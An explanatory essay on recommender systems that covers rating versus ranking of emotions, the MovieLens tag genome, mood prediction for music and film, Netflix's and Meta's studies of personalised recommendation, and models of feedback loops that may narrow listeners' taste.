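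People using FeelTrace agree more closely on the average valence of a recording than on how much valence rises and falls within it. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency for which researchers usually accept 0.7, was 0.92 for average valence but only 0.49 and 0.45 for the size of the rises and falls. When raters traced one five-minute conversation, some reported rapid swings and others a slow drift.

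A possible explanation comes from the psychologist Harry Helson, who proposed in the mid-twentieth century that people judge each experience against a weighted average of earlier ones. If he was right, a listener who rates the ballad 4 for melancholy after ten party tracks may not mean the same thing as one who rates it 4 after ten laments. A direct comparison gives both listeners the same reference point.

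Comparisons were more reliable than numerical ratings in several of the experiments that Yannakakis and colleagues review. When people judged how intense an emotion was, scales built from their comparisons had alphas of 0.94 to 0.98, against 0.82 to 0.87 for ratings. In a study of English and Chinese pop songs, listeners found ranking easier than rating, and their rankings changed less than their ratings when they repeated the task.

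In *Grounding Truth via Ordinal Annotation*, Yannakakis and Martínez tested the idea on video with a tool called AffectRank. It has eight buttons for changes in valence, arousal or both, such as "more pleasant" or "more active and less pleasant". Raters press a button only when they notice a change. Four researchers with training in emotion labelling used both AffectRank and FeelTrace on five videos. Two showed people talking to an artificial character, and three showed people playing a video game.

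To compare the tools, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement between raters and Dₑ is the disagreement chance would produce. If raters disagreed 30% of the time and chance would produce 50%, α would be 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Agreement between raters on valence reached 0.41 with AffectRank, while FeelTrace's averaged positions produced lower agreement on both valence and arousal. When the researchers treated AffectRank's eight buttons as unordered categories, agreement on valence dropped to between 0.27 and 0.29, which was still higher than FeelTrace's, so offering raters fewer options seems to help even without ranking. Converting the FeelTrace recordings into rises and falls raised agreement on arousal to about AffectRank's level, but agreement on valence stayed much lower.

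Agreement scores depend heavily on the measure used. The same FeelTrace data scored as high as 0.90 for valence on Cronbach's alpha, which ignores any constant gap between a strict rater and a generous one. Krippendorff's alpha, when applied to numerical ratings, counts that gap as disagreement. Even AffectRank's best score is far below 1, and the experiment was small, with four raters and five videos.

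### Objections to ranking

Yannakakis and colleagues address the objection that a ranking discards information about how strong an emotion is. They argue that the extra detail in a rating is mostly noise, and that a model trained on rankings can still produce a continuous score. They also address the objection that a ranking means nothing without a reference point, arguing that ratings also have reference points, which are hidden and shift during the session.

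Comparing rankings between people is harder to defend because they may not share a scale. The saddest song one listener knows may be only mildly sad to another. The three researchers suggest giving everyone the same reference items and measuring how well raters agree, which would at least reveal differences in scale.

Another concern is the number of comparisons required, although a sorting procedure needs only a small fraction of the possible pairs. Ranking a long list is tiring, but raters can pick their top three or five instead. Finally, averages and many standard statistical tests don't apply to ranks. The researchers respond that suitable alternatives exist, and that using the familiar tests on ratings only hides the difficulty.

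These replies are most convincing for emotions that change from moment to moment, where ratings did worst. They are weaker for the overall mood of a recording, where FeelTrace users were already consistent. The intensity scales built from comparisons also passed tests for equal steps, which is some evidence against the larger claim that emotions are ordinal by nature. Yannakakis and colleagues take this result as a sign that the problem comes from how people report emotions, not from the emotions themselves. A music service that wants one melancholy label per song could reasonably keep its five-step ratings and fit a cumulative model to them.

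### How disagreement limits accuracy

If one listener rates a ballad 2 for melancholy and another rates it 4, a model that gives each song a single score can't match both. Any prediction from 2 to 4 is off by an average of one point, and any prediction outside that range does worse. A better model can't remove this error unless it is also given information about who is listening.

The same person can also rate the same track differently the second time. *Memo2496* (Li, Chen and Zhang, 2025) describes a collection of 2,496 instrumental tracks that 30 musically trained raters labelled for valence and arousal. Before starting, each rater practised on 20 tracks, one of which was a hidden repeat. Raters whose two answers for the repeated track were more than 0.25 apart, on a disc with a radius of 1, got further instruction. This checks that people can use the tool, but one repeat is weak evidence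 of how consistent they remained over the 1,664 tracks that each went on to label. Earlier research cited in the paper found that listeners' repeated ratings of the same music differed by about 8% of the scale, or a third of a step on a scale from 1 to 5.

Averaging removes much of this noise. Suppose listeners' ratings of the ballad are spread around 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The average rating from a panel of 25 people would have a standard deviation of 0.2, because the standard deviation is divided by the square root of the number of people. A model that always predicted 3.5 would typically miss the panel's average by about 0.16 and a single listener's rating by about 0.8. The same model could therefore look excellent when tested against panel averages and mediocre when tested against individual ratings.

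### The tag genome

Some of the most detailed evidence of how well software can predict people's descriptions comes from films. GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, runs the film recommender MovieLens, where users tag films with words such as "quirky" or "violent". The group's tag genome estimates how strongly each tag applies to each film.

The researchers first surveyed MovieLens users about how strongly particular tags applied to films they had seen, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very strongly"), with a "not sure" option. According to GroupLens, 679 people gave 58,903 answers. Removing the 7,740 "not sure" answers left 51,163 for training and testing.

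The model predicts these answers from material that people had already contributed:

- whether anyone had attached the tag to the film, and how closely the tag matched the film's other tags
- how often the tag appeared in 2.6 million reviews from the film site IMDb, and how closely it matched the language of the film's reviews
- the film's average star rating, and whether its ratings resembled those of films with the tag

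Another feature came from a separate regression that used the other features to estimate whether users would have attached the tag. Because the model compares a tag with a film's other tags and reviews, it can identify a film as violent even if nobody used that exact word. None of the features comes from the film's pictures or sound.

The researchers combined the features in a multilevel regression, which lets each feature's weight vary between tags while still learning from all the tags together. Reviewers might mention "zombies" in nearly every review of a zombie film but seldom write "thought-provoking" about a film that made them think, so the same word count can mean different things for different tags. Learning from all the tags helps with those that have few survey answers. GroupLens' *Tag Genome Data Set README* describes the resulting dataset, which has about 11 million scores from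 0 to 1, one for each pairing of 9,734 films with 1,128 tags. The scores may be slightly less accurate for obscure films.

Kotkov, Maslov and Neovius replaced the regression with a small neural network called TagDL in *Revisiting the Tag Relevance Prediction Problem* (2021). TagDL used the same eight features plus the identity of the tag. They tested both models by splitting the survey answers into ten parts and predicting each part from the other nine. Predicting the overall average for every film and tag gave a mean error of 1.451 steps. The regression's mean error was 0.833 steps, and TagDL's was 2.6% lower, at 0.811.

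Survey respondents often disagreed when rating the same tag for the same film. The standard deviation of their answers averaged 0.74 steps, with 0.87 for subjective tags such as "awesome soundtrack" and 0.71 for objective ones such as "dogs" or "courtroom". Taste can hardly explain disagreement over whether a film has dogs in it, and Kotkov and colleagues suggest that people may have forgotten scenes or used the scale differently. The two judges who sorted the tags into subjective and objective also often disagreed.

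Because of these conflicts, the researchers calculate that no model giving everyone the same answer could have an error below 0.19. The practical limit is probably much higher, because 34,071 of the 40,013 combinations of film and tag had only one rating, which left no room for disagreement. The remaining combinations account for about 17,000 ratings, and if all the unavoidable error falls on those, it averages about 0.57 steps. TagDL's error of 0.811 looks much better compared with 0.57 than with 0.19, though films and tags with several ratings may not be typical.

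Both models treat the survey answers as numbers with equal steps between them. As a result, TagDL's published scores range from −0.07 to 1.13, so some fall outside the scale, which can't happen with a cumulative model.

### Movie Tuner

The tag genome's main application was Movie Tuner, which let MovieLens users ask, for example, for a film like *Pulp Fiction* but less violent. Vig (2010), in *Intelligent Tagging Interfaces*, explains that the new film had to differ noticeably in the chosen quality but stay similar in other ways, since someone making that request probably doesn't want *The Sound of Music*. Users could also combine requests, such as less violence and more action.

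In the first three weeks, 700 of the 1,600 people who saw Movie Tuner made a total of 7,000 requests. A later seven-week trial had 2,531 users. These figures show that people were willing to try it, but they don't measure whether people found better films.

Some individual scores were badly wrong. The Star Tribune, a Minnesota newspaper, found "serial killer" among the tags for *The Social Network*, a drama about the founding of Facebook. The average error can be below one step even when some scores are this wrong, and users who ask for less of what a tag describes will notice such mistakes.

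Vig also tested tags as explanations for recommendations and found that users preferred subjective tags such as "funny", "poignant" and "witty" to factual ones. Raters disagree more about subjective tags, so the descriptions people find most useful are among the hardest to predict for everyone at once.

### Mood in music

Models predict arousal from a recording more accurately than they predict valence. Loudness, tempo and the brightness of the sound all help predict arousal. Valence depends more on context, and a model trained to predict it from one kind of music often fails on another.

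A comparison published in 2011 tested how well models predict listeners' valence and arousal ratings within and across musical genres. It used nine collections of classical, film, popular and mixed music, and the models based their predictions on 39 features of the audio. Within a genre, they explained 43% of the variance in valence and 62% in arousal. Across genres, these figures fell to 16% and 43%. A service that tested its valence model only on film music could therefore greatly overestimate how well it would work on pop.

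Data on who listens to a song can predict its mood better than the audio can. Korzeniowski and Nieto showed this in 2020 with their AllMusic collection, which has 188 mood tags. They trained the same type of classifier on vectors from audio models and on vectors from 28 million plays by about a million listeners. The classifier trained on listening data did better on all but 20 tags. More than half of those 20 described related moods, so audio seems to have an advantage for one family of moods.

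Listening data can predict a song's mood because people tend to return to the moods they like. On average, 65% of a listener's plays had that listener's most common mood tag. If the people who play a song mostly play melancholy songs, that song is probably melancholy too.

The way AllMusic assigns its tags may have exaggerated the listening model's advantage. Its experts tag whole albums, and the researchers gave every track its album's tags. They then split the tracks at random, so songs from one album could appear in both the training and the test data. People who play one song from an album often play the others, which would help the model predict a track's tags by identifying its album. A fairer test would put all of an album's tracks in either the training or the test data, and have experts label every song. Listening data also can't help with a song that nobody has played yet.

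In 2025, Li and colleagues built a specialised network for Memo2496. It combines two representations of the sound, one of which imitates the inner ear's filtering. They compared it with earlier emotion models and with general audio encoders, which are trained on sound for many purposes. Their model had the highest accuracy for arousal on two of three music collections and for valence on the third, but it didn't come first on every test.

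The main test was also fairly easy. The models only had to classify valence or arousal as above or below the midpoint, so a slightly pleasant track and a joyful one counted as the same. The raters were all specialists from one Chinese university, aged 18 to 28, and the tracks had no vocals. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models still generalise poorly, because listeners differ and the links between sound and emotion vary across data sets and cultures. More consistent labels from trained raters wouldn't solve that problem if other listeners hear the music differently.

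### Mood and beauty in film

In a 2014 study, Tarvainen and colleagues compared how well models predict viewers' ratings of the style, aesthetics and mood of film scenes. They showed 73 viewers 14 scenes from mainstream films. Style meant concrete qualities such as brightness and pace, and aesthetics meant more abstract impressions such as beauty. The models used 192 numbers computed from the picture, sound and editing. For each scene, the researchers trained the models on the other 13 and predicted its average rating, which came from 27 to 39 viewers.

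The models predicted mood and style better than a guess based on the average of the other scenes, but failed to predict aesthetic judgements. Beauty may depend on things that brightness, volume and cutting speed can't capture, such as the acting or what the scene means in the story. Alternatively, 13 training scenes may have been too few for a model with 192 inputs to learn a complicated relationship. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is poor evidence that software can't predict aesthetic judgements in general.

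Felt emotion was about as easy to predict as perceived emotion, even though viewers disagreed more about what they felt. The models predicted averages across viewers, which hide much of that disagreement. A service can't infer how tense a scene will make a particular viewer from how tense it makes the average viewer.

The later study by Tarvainen and colleagues suggests that better features could improve predictions of mood. It used 50 scenes and added estimates of more complex content, including the emotions in actors' faces and in the dialogue. These estimates were related to different aspects of mood than simple measures such as brightness and volume were. Mood ratings also varied with how scenes used music and dialogue, so a model might do better by treating those types of scene separately.

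### Why genre is hard to score

Listeners can often name a song's genre from a very short extract, and software has also done well at matching genre labels. But there is no agreed list of genres to score against. Genres are cultural conventions that grow out of scenes, audiences and record shops as well as sounds, so two catalogues can divide the same music differently. If one files a ballad under "jazz" and another files it under "vocal", a classifier that correctly predicts the first catalogue's label will be marked wrong against the second.

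Researchers disagree about how clearly film genres are defined. Kotkov and colleagues counted genres as objective tags because their definitions are relatively strict. In a 2020 film study, however, Tarvainen and colleagues attributed the difficulty of automatic genre classification partly to the fact that films, and especially single scenes, don't fit neatly into genres. Both views could be right about different cases, since few people would dispute that a cartoon is animation, but many might argue over whether a bleak comedy is a drama.

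A genre classifier's accuracy measures how well it agrees with one particular set of labels. Asking how strongly each genre applies doesn't avoid this problem, because someone still has to choose the list of genres.

A service can also group songs by audience, using the vectors from collaborative filtering. This might put a quiet jazz ballad with a sad folk song. Such groups may be more useful for recommendation than traditional genres, but they could change with listeners' habits even though the recordings stay the same.

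### From the average listener to one listener

Most of the models in this section predict one answer per item for all users. Kotkov and colleagues distinguish this from personalised prediction, which estimates how strongly a particular user would say that a tag applies. A personalised model can learn, for example, that one user calls a song melancholy only if it is devastating. Disagreement between people then no longer limits the model's accuracy, but the user's own inconsistency still does.

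Predicting whether someone will like a song also requires estimating their taste. Vig estimated how much a person liked each film tag from their ratings of films with that tag, so that his system could explain, for example, that it recommended *Fargo* because the user liked quirky films.

Matchbox's results showed how well rating habits alone can predict ratings. *Netflix Prize* (2009), a blog post about Netflix's public contest to improve its rating predictions, describes a baseline that averages a film's mean rating with a user's mean rating. If the film averages 3.45 and the user averages 2.55, the baseline predicts 3. It adjusts for a popular film and a strict rater, but it would predict the same rating for the same film from two equally strict users with opposite tastes. A model's accuracy is evidence that it has learned someone's taste only if it beats this kind of baseline.

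Predicting an individual's judgements takes data about that person, such as survey answers, which Meta used in its work on Facebook, or past ratings and plays. These data can go out of date. Vig gives the example of Fred, who rated many zombie films highly because he loved them as a child but has since lost interest. His ratings were accurate when he gave them, but a recommender that relies on them will keep offering him zombie films unless he can correct it.

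## The case for showing people what they are predicted to like

The largest music services each offer over 100 million tracks, which would take about 570 years to play at three minutes each. A listener will hear only a tiny part of the catalogue however they choose, and the search box helps only with music they already know about. Economists call the time and effort of finding something good a search cost. It is high for songs and films because people have to play one to learn whether they like it.

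A chart of the most popular items is the simplest way to help people find things they like, and it works well if people mostly agree. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) analyses a model in which an item's value to a person is (1 − ρ) times a quality that everyone perceives alike, plus ρ times a taste that varies between people. If the catalogue is large and both parts roughly follow a bell curve, the gain from the best common ranking is proportional to 1 − ρ, and the gain from a personalised one to √((1 − ρ)² + ρ²). Personalising therefore adds only 0.6% to the gain from the common ranking when ρ is 0.1, but 41% when ρ is 0.5. The case for personalised recommendation depends on people's tastes differing a good deal.

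Makers of less famous work can also gain from good predictions. Suppose one listener in 200 would love a jazz singer's ballad. The song is unlikely to reach a chart, but on a service with 100 million listeners it has 500,000 potential fans. A recommender that can identify those listeners helps both them and the singer.

A two-year experiment supports this argument, although it concerned furniture rather than content. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) compared personalised product lists with bestseller lists for 9 million customers of Wayfair, a US online retailer. Customers who saw personalised lists were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Products from small and niche sellers were 15% more likely to appear at the top. Return rates are better evidence of a good match than clicks, because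 customers decide whether to return a product after seeing it at home.

Korganbekova and Zuber also simulated what would happen if the retailer could use only the last seven days of each customer's browsing. The algorithm's accuracy fell by nearly half, it relied more on popular products, and small sellers' revenue dropped by 5.6%. This suggests that accurate predictions help sellers whose products aren't bestsellers.

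Personalised rankings can benefit shoppers, even though a retailer could also use its predictions to promote whatever earns it most. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) used a randomised experiment to infer what one large online retailer's algorithm was optimising. The algorithm gave some weight to profit, but personalised rankings still substantially raised consumer surplus, the difference between what purchases are worth to buyers and what they pay. *The Personalization Paradox* (Kaye, 2025) uses data from the travel company Expedia and finds that better matches weaken price competition between hotels. This matters less on Netflix or Spotify, where one subscription covers the whole catalogue.

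### Separating taste from the effect of a recommendation

Streaming services have no equivalent of product returns. If Netflix puts a folk music documentary at the top of Anna's home page because she is likely to watch it, and she does, she might have found it anyway. Netflix attributes about 80% of viewing to recommendations, but that figure counts everything people reached through a recommendation, including anything they would have watched without one.

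Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, built a model to separate the two. It assumes that each day a member watches either one title or nothing, and it gives every title a utility:

utility = taste match + recommendation bonus + random noise

The taste match is a dot product of two vectors, as in collaborative filtering, but the model recalculates the member's vector as her viewing history grows. The bonus applies only if the title is on her home page. Its size depends on the title and on its position: in the large banner, among the 25 most prominent titles, or among the top 100. If u is the utility without the noise, the probability of watching title j is

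P(j) = e^(uⱼ) / (1 + Σ e^(uₖ))

where the sum covers the whole catalogue and the 1 stands for watching nothing.

Netflix's recommender varies some of its recommendations by chance, so members with similar histories see somewhat different home pages. This lets the model separate members' taste for a title from the effect of recommending it. If members who are recommended a title watch it more often than similar members who aren't, the model attributes the difference to the recommendation. This works only if the differences between their pages are effectively random once the model has accounted for all the information the recommender had about them.

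The researchers fitted the model to five weeks of viewing by about two million US Netflix members, who had roughly 7,000 titles to choose from. They then checked it against an experiment with eight groups of about a million members each. Netflix showed each group more of one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and less of everything else. The predicted and actual shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86.

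They used the fitted model to simulate replacing Netflix's recommender with three simpler ones. Engagement here is the chance that a member watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squared viewing shares of all titles, which is 0.5 if two titles split all viewing equally and 0.1 if ten do.

| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |
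| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Matrix factorization is the standard way to learn the vectors in collaborative filtering, and Netflix was using a version of it around 2015. The current system is estimated to spread viewing almost as widely as random recommendations would, while getting people to watch considerably more.

The 4% figure may overstate the current system's advantage, because the simulated alternative was a plain, untuned version that Netflix never used. Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates are more likely to be too low, since members would trust a worse recommender less and follow its suggestions less often. The experiment can't settle this, because it tested changes about the size of a routine update, which are much smaller than replacing the whole system. The table also gives context for the 80% figure. Even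 with random recommendations, members would watch something on 84% as many days as they do now.

### Who gains from targeting

The researchers also asked why people who receive a recommendation are so much more likely to watch the title than an average member who doesn't. In an invented example, an average member has a 1% chance of watching the folk documentary without a recommendation and a 2% chance with one. For Anna, who likes such films, the chances are 8% and 15%. The gap between Anna with the recommendation and the average member without it is 14 percentage points. Seven of these come from selection, because Anna was already more likely to watch. One comes from exposure, the increase an average member gets from a recommendation. The other six come from targeting, because the recommendation raises Anna's chance by 7 points instead of 1.

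For a typical recommended title on Netflix, the shares were 51.3% selection, 6.8% exposure and 41.9% targeting. Defenders of personalisation can fairly say that merely showing a title explains little of the gap. But the targeting share depends partly on the model's assumption that a title in a given position gets the same bonus for every member. In the example, a bonus of 0.7 adds 7 points for Anna and 1 for the average member, because a fixed bonus adds more to a probability of 8% than to one of 1%. The model can't represent two people who like a title equally but differ in how readily they follow recommendations.

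Targeting helped moderately popular titles most. Hits appeal to nearly everyone, so it matters less who sees them, and the most obscure titles may be too niche to target effectively. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix members that found a similar pattern as the recommender improved. Targeting therefore seems to help lesser-known creators who already have a modest audience, and to do much less for those with almost none.

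Zielnicki and colleagues, most of them Netflix employees, decline to say how much better off members are. Their model measures whether people watch, and people sometimes watch things they don't much like.

### Asking viewers what matches their interests

Meta argues that models trained only on engagement signals favour videos that hold attention in the short term but miss what people care about. To try to close that gap on Facebook Reels, Meta trained its User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model on what viewers say about videos.

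Each day, Meta randomly selects some viewing sessions and asks the viewer about a video they have just seen, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The viewer answers on a five-point scale.

People who answer surveys differ from people who ignore them, so Meta weights the answers. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta did this in a related study that included the same question. The team estimated each person's chance of responding from facts such as age, region, activity and time on the platform, then gave more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to respond. If heavy users answer 10% of the time and light users 2%, for instance, each light user's answer counts five times as much as a heavy user's. Weighting can't correct for differences that aren't captured by the facts used in the estimate. For example, if people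 skip the survey when they are bored, the answers will still make the videos look better than they are.

Meta then reduces the five-point scale to yes or no, which simplifies the model and removes some noise but loses detail that an ordinal model would keep. For a similar survey question, Bakhshi and colleagues counted the top two answers as yes and the bottom two as no, and discarded the middle one because including it made the predictions worse.

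Meta collects thousands of survey answers a day, which is few for a service of Facebook's size. UTIS is therefore a small model that takes the main ranking model's predictions, along with some features of the viewer and the video. The main model has already learned from engagement signals how likely Anna is to finish, like or share a reel. UTIS only has to learn what those predictions imply about her survey answer. It might learn that a video she will probably finish but never share is a weaker match than its viewing time suggests. It can then estimate the chance of a yes for people who have never seen the survey.

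The ranking score includes the estimate as an input. Videos with a high estimate get a modest boost, and those with a low one move down. Meta also uses the estimates earlier, to gather candidates closer to each viewer's interests. Bakhshi and colleagues give the rule for their own survey model. It raises a video if its estimate is above 0.76, lowers it if the estimate is below 0.38, and otherwise makes no change. The boost is fixed, but the penalty grows as the estimate falls.

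### How much the survey model improved

Meta compared UTIS with an older rule for guessing people's interests. Precision, the share of predicted matches that viewers confirmed, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%, so more than a third of UTIS's predicted matches were still wrong. Recall, the share of real matches that the method found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%.

In a randomised test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. A 5.4% rise would take high ratings from 50 in every 100 to about 53. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and people came back more reliably.

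Lv, Hogg and colleagues, who built UTIS, argue in their abstract for RecSys' *Wednesday Poster Session* (2025) that rules based on past engagement easily get caught in the feedback loop, and that training on survey answers reduces the resulting bias. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) likewise treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of satisfaction.

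The precision figures support this conclusion less strongly than they appear to. UTIS had better labels than the old rule, but it was also a trained model with much richer inputs, and the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed. A fairer test of the labels would train the same small model once on survey answers and once on likes. The higher ratings are more convincing because they come from a live test, though some improvement was likely because Meta judged the system by the question it was trained on.

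Surveys also fix only part of the feedback loop. Anna can say that a video she watched to the end was a poor match, but Meta asks only about videos it has shown her.

### Existing interests and return visits

A more basic objection is that Meta asks how well a video matches the interests a viewer already has. If Anna has never heard flamenco, she might truthfully answer "not at all" about her first flamenco video, even if she would come to love flamenco. Meta replies that UTIS led to more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones, and that a match can involve a video's mood, sound or style as well as its topic. This answers the objection that the system pushes everyone towards the same popular videos, but it doesn't show that the system takes people beyond their existing interests, since a jazz fan could be shown more obscure jazz videos. Meta lists more diverse recommendations among the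 improvements still to make.

Critics can also object that Meta judges success by retention, which benefits the company whether or not it benefits the viewer. Defenders reply that people come back to a service that serves them well. Donnelly and colleagues similarly suggest that wanting to keep customers gives retailers a reason to put customers' interests first.

Bakhshi and colleagues' results complicate that reply. They tested whether survey answers helped predict if someone would return the next day. Without survey answers, their model was right 78.0% of the time. Adding answers about matching interests raised this to 78.2%, not a significant improvement, and asking whether the video was worth the viewer's time didn't help either. Asking how likely people were to return for more posts like this one raised it to 83.0%.

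This is consistent with Meta's finding that UTIS improved retention, because one good match may have little effect on whether someone visits tomorrow while hundreds together have a noticeable one. But it does suggest that matching people's interests is different from getting them to return. A company that cares most about retention has a reason to replace the question about interests with the one about returning, which Bakhshi and colleagues recommend as a ranking signal. Whether that would still serve people better depends partly on which of their preferences should count.

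When the team used predicted answers to the new question in ranking, viewers gave fewer "not interested" responses and made fewer reports of bad content, so they seem to have benefited too. The test lasted 14 days, and Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether users benefit in the longer run.

Defenders can cite Wayfair's two-year experiment, in which customers returned fewer chairs. This suggests that customers were happier with what they bought, but it doesn't show what happened to their taste. Running Meta's survey for years wouldn't show that either. Daily answers would let the model keep up as Anna's interests changed, but she would still report a good match if the recommendations had caused the change.

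## The case that accurate prediction keeps taste narrow

When Meta asks Anna whether a video matches her interests, it takes those interests as given, as does a recommender that learns from her past plays. Critics argue that such a recommender can narrow her listening without anyone intending it. It predicts that she will like what she liked before, shows her more of it, and counts the resulting plays as evidence that the prediction was right.

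An invented example with two genres shows how this could happen. Anna's taste for genre A is p = 0.60, meaning that she would choose it 60% of the time if both genres were equally easy to find. The recommender favours the safer bet, so A's share of what it shows her is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

which comes to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. If Anna's taste is fixed, only her exposure is skewed. She hears 69% A for as long as she uses the service, and if she left she would go back to choosing it 60% of the time.

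Now suppose her taste moves a tenth of the way towards what she hears each round. After one round p is 0.60 + 0.1 × (0.692 − 0.60) = 0.609. The recommender then raises A's share to 71%, and her taste moves again. It reaches 0.72 after ten rounds and 0.86 after twenty, and keeps climbing towards 1. A listener who started at 0.40 would move just as far in the other direction.

This result depends on the assumptions that Anna's taste moves towards what she is shown and that the recommender over-represents the genre she already prefers. If it showed the genres in exact proportion to her taste, p would stay at 0.60 however strongly exposure affected her. The published models are more elaborate, but their conclusions also depend on their assumptions about taste.

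### Fixed tastes and repeated training

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates recommenders that train on behaviour they have already influenced. The 100 simulated users have fixed tastes. Each user picks one item per round, without repeats, and ten new items arrive every round. Users know fairly well how much they would enjoy each item, but they favour items near the top of the list. An item in tenth place gets about 16% of the weight it would get in first place.

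The researchers compared four kinds of recommender with an ideal one that ranks items by each user's true enjoyment. In one version of the experiment, each recommender trained once, after 50 rounds in which users saw only new items in random order. In the other, each retrained every round after the first ten, using all user behaviour up to that point.

To measure how alike two users' choices were, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If two people have each played ten songs and five are the same, the result is 5/15, or 0.33. They paired each user with the one who was most similar according to the recommender's data, then compared the pair's overlap with what it would have been under the ideal recommender.

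After one round of training, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, all four recommenders pushed overlap above the ideal level, and it kept rising without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users who enjoyed their choices less also tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour.

This result concerns how alike people became, and it is little evidence of whether each person's own choices became less varied. It can't show a shift in preferences either, because tastes were fixed. People became more alike because users favour items near the top, while the recommender treats their choices as pure expressions of taste. That mistake can be partly corrected. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the training data could both raise enjoyment and reduce overlap.

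The result also depends on how the researchers measured overlap. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) points out that the pairs changed whenever the recommender retrained, although the users' true tastes did not. Under a different but equally reasonable definition, some recommenders did not make users more alike than the ideal one did. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which avoids this problem, and still found extra overlap. It was greatest when the recommender ranked items by popularity and smallest when it matched items to users by their attributes.

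### When liking grows with exposure

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose tastes change. She has an interest score for each item, which the logistic function converts into the chance that she clicks on it. A score of 0 gives a 50% chance, and a score of 1 gives 73%. Her response then moves the score by a small step. For about half of the items, a click raises the score and ignoring the item lowers it. Once the score for one of these items is above zero, she is more likely to click than not, so the score tends to rise, which makes the next click more likely.

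The DeepMind researchers call interest "degenerate" if it eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it started. They prove that this happens to interest in any item that keeps appearing forever, provided that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. If each change in interest is also limited in size and the average push outwards doesn't shrink towards zero, interest goes to one extreme and doesn't come back.

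In their main simulation, each recommender chose five of 100 items to show in each of 5,000 rounds. One recommender had exact data on the user's current interests and always showed her five favourite items. It moved her interests away from their starting point faster than two standard algorithms that had to learn from her clicks. Random selection moved them most slowly but still pushed them towards extremes. In this model, whether interests become extreme depends on the user's psychology, and the recommender affects how fast it happens.

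The perfect predictor narrowed taste quickly, which is the clearest support for the idea that accuracy itself narrows taste. But a slightly less accurate predictor narrowed it faster, because small errors sometimes led it to show items whose appeal grew even more quickly with exposure. Only larger errors slowed the narrowing.

Jiang and colleagues' best remedy is to combine continual exploration with a catalogue that grows at a steady rate, so that the system never has to keep showing the same item. This stopped the runaway growth for both learning algorithms, but not for the perfect predictor, which doesn't explore. Music services add songs constantly, but the items in the model can also be categories, and new genres appear far more slowly.

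The argument depends most on the assumption that liking something leads people to like it more. In the simplest version of the model, interest changes by a fixed proportion each round. If it grows by 10%, an interest of 1 becomes 2.59 after ten rounds. If it shrinks by 10%, as it might when people tire of things, it falls to 0.35 and keeps shrinking, however often the item appears.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, make a similar assumption about the vectors used in collaborative filtering. They give a person's taste vector p and an item's vector q a length of 1, so that the dot product p·q runs from −1 (strong dislike) to 1 (a perfect match). After the person consumes the item, her taste becomes

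p + η(p·q)q

rescaled to length 1, where η sets how impressionable she is. If she likes the item, her taste moves towards it, and if she dislikes it, her taste moves away.

Suppose η = 0.1 and a service shows Anna the same kind of song every round. If her initial match with it is 0.6, the match rises to 0.89 after ten rounds and 0.98 after twenty. If she barely likes it at first, with a match of 0.2, the match reaches 0.81 after twenty rounds and 0.99 after forty. The recommender can therefore pick almost anything she mildly likes and repeat it until a high predicted rating is accurate, even if something else would have suited her better. High predicted ratings in this model are poor evidence that the recommender has identified what suits its users.

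If the recommender gives each person only the closest available item, their taste drifts towards it, and people with somewhat different tastes end up with the same one. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse". They show that a recommender can avoid it by choosing at random from a mix of items that pull a person's taste in different directions, in proportions that make the pulls roughly cancel out. The method requires a sufficiently varied catalogue, knowledge of the person's original taste, and a person who becomes less impressionable over time.

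Tastes can change in this way without personalisation. Dean and Morgenstern cite earlier work that used the same rule for updating tastes, in which everyone saw the same content and the population still split into two opposing camps.

Neither of these models requires the recommender to be wrong about how taste works. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) studies a recommender that wrongly treats tastes as fixed while its recommendations change them. The more it relied on what had already worked, the more it could polarise users' tastes. But under some conditions it still learned those tastes correctly, so a false assumption about users doesn't always produce false predictions.

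### Familiarity, boredom and short tests

Most people have tired of a song after hearing it too often, which can't happen in a model where more experience always increases enjoyment. *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, by Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto's business school, describes a 2026 model that includes this effect. Knight builds on what economists call consumption capital, meaning past experience that makes a person enjoy something more. In the standard version, which Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, more experience always increases enjoyment. In Knight's version, it does so only up to a point, after which enjoyment falls as the style goes stale. A break from the style can restore enjoyment.

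An invented example shows why this causes trouble for a service that tests new music. Suppose Anna rates her enjoyment of pop at a steady 5 out of 10. Flamenco gives her only 2 the first time, but each hearing adds half a point until it reaches 8 at the thirteenth. Over the first ten hearings flamenco averages 4.25, so a test of that length would favour pop even though it measured her enjoyment correctly. After thirteen hearings both have given her the same total enjoyment, and from then on flamenco is 3 points better each time until she tires of it.

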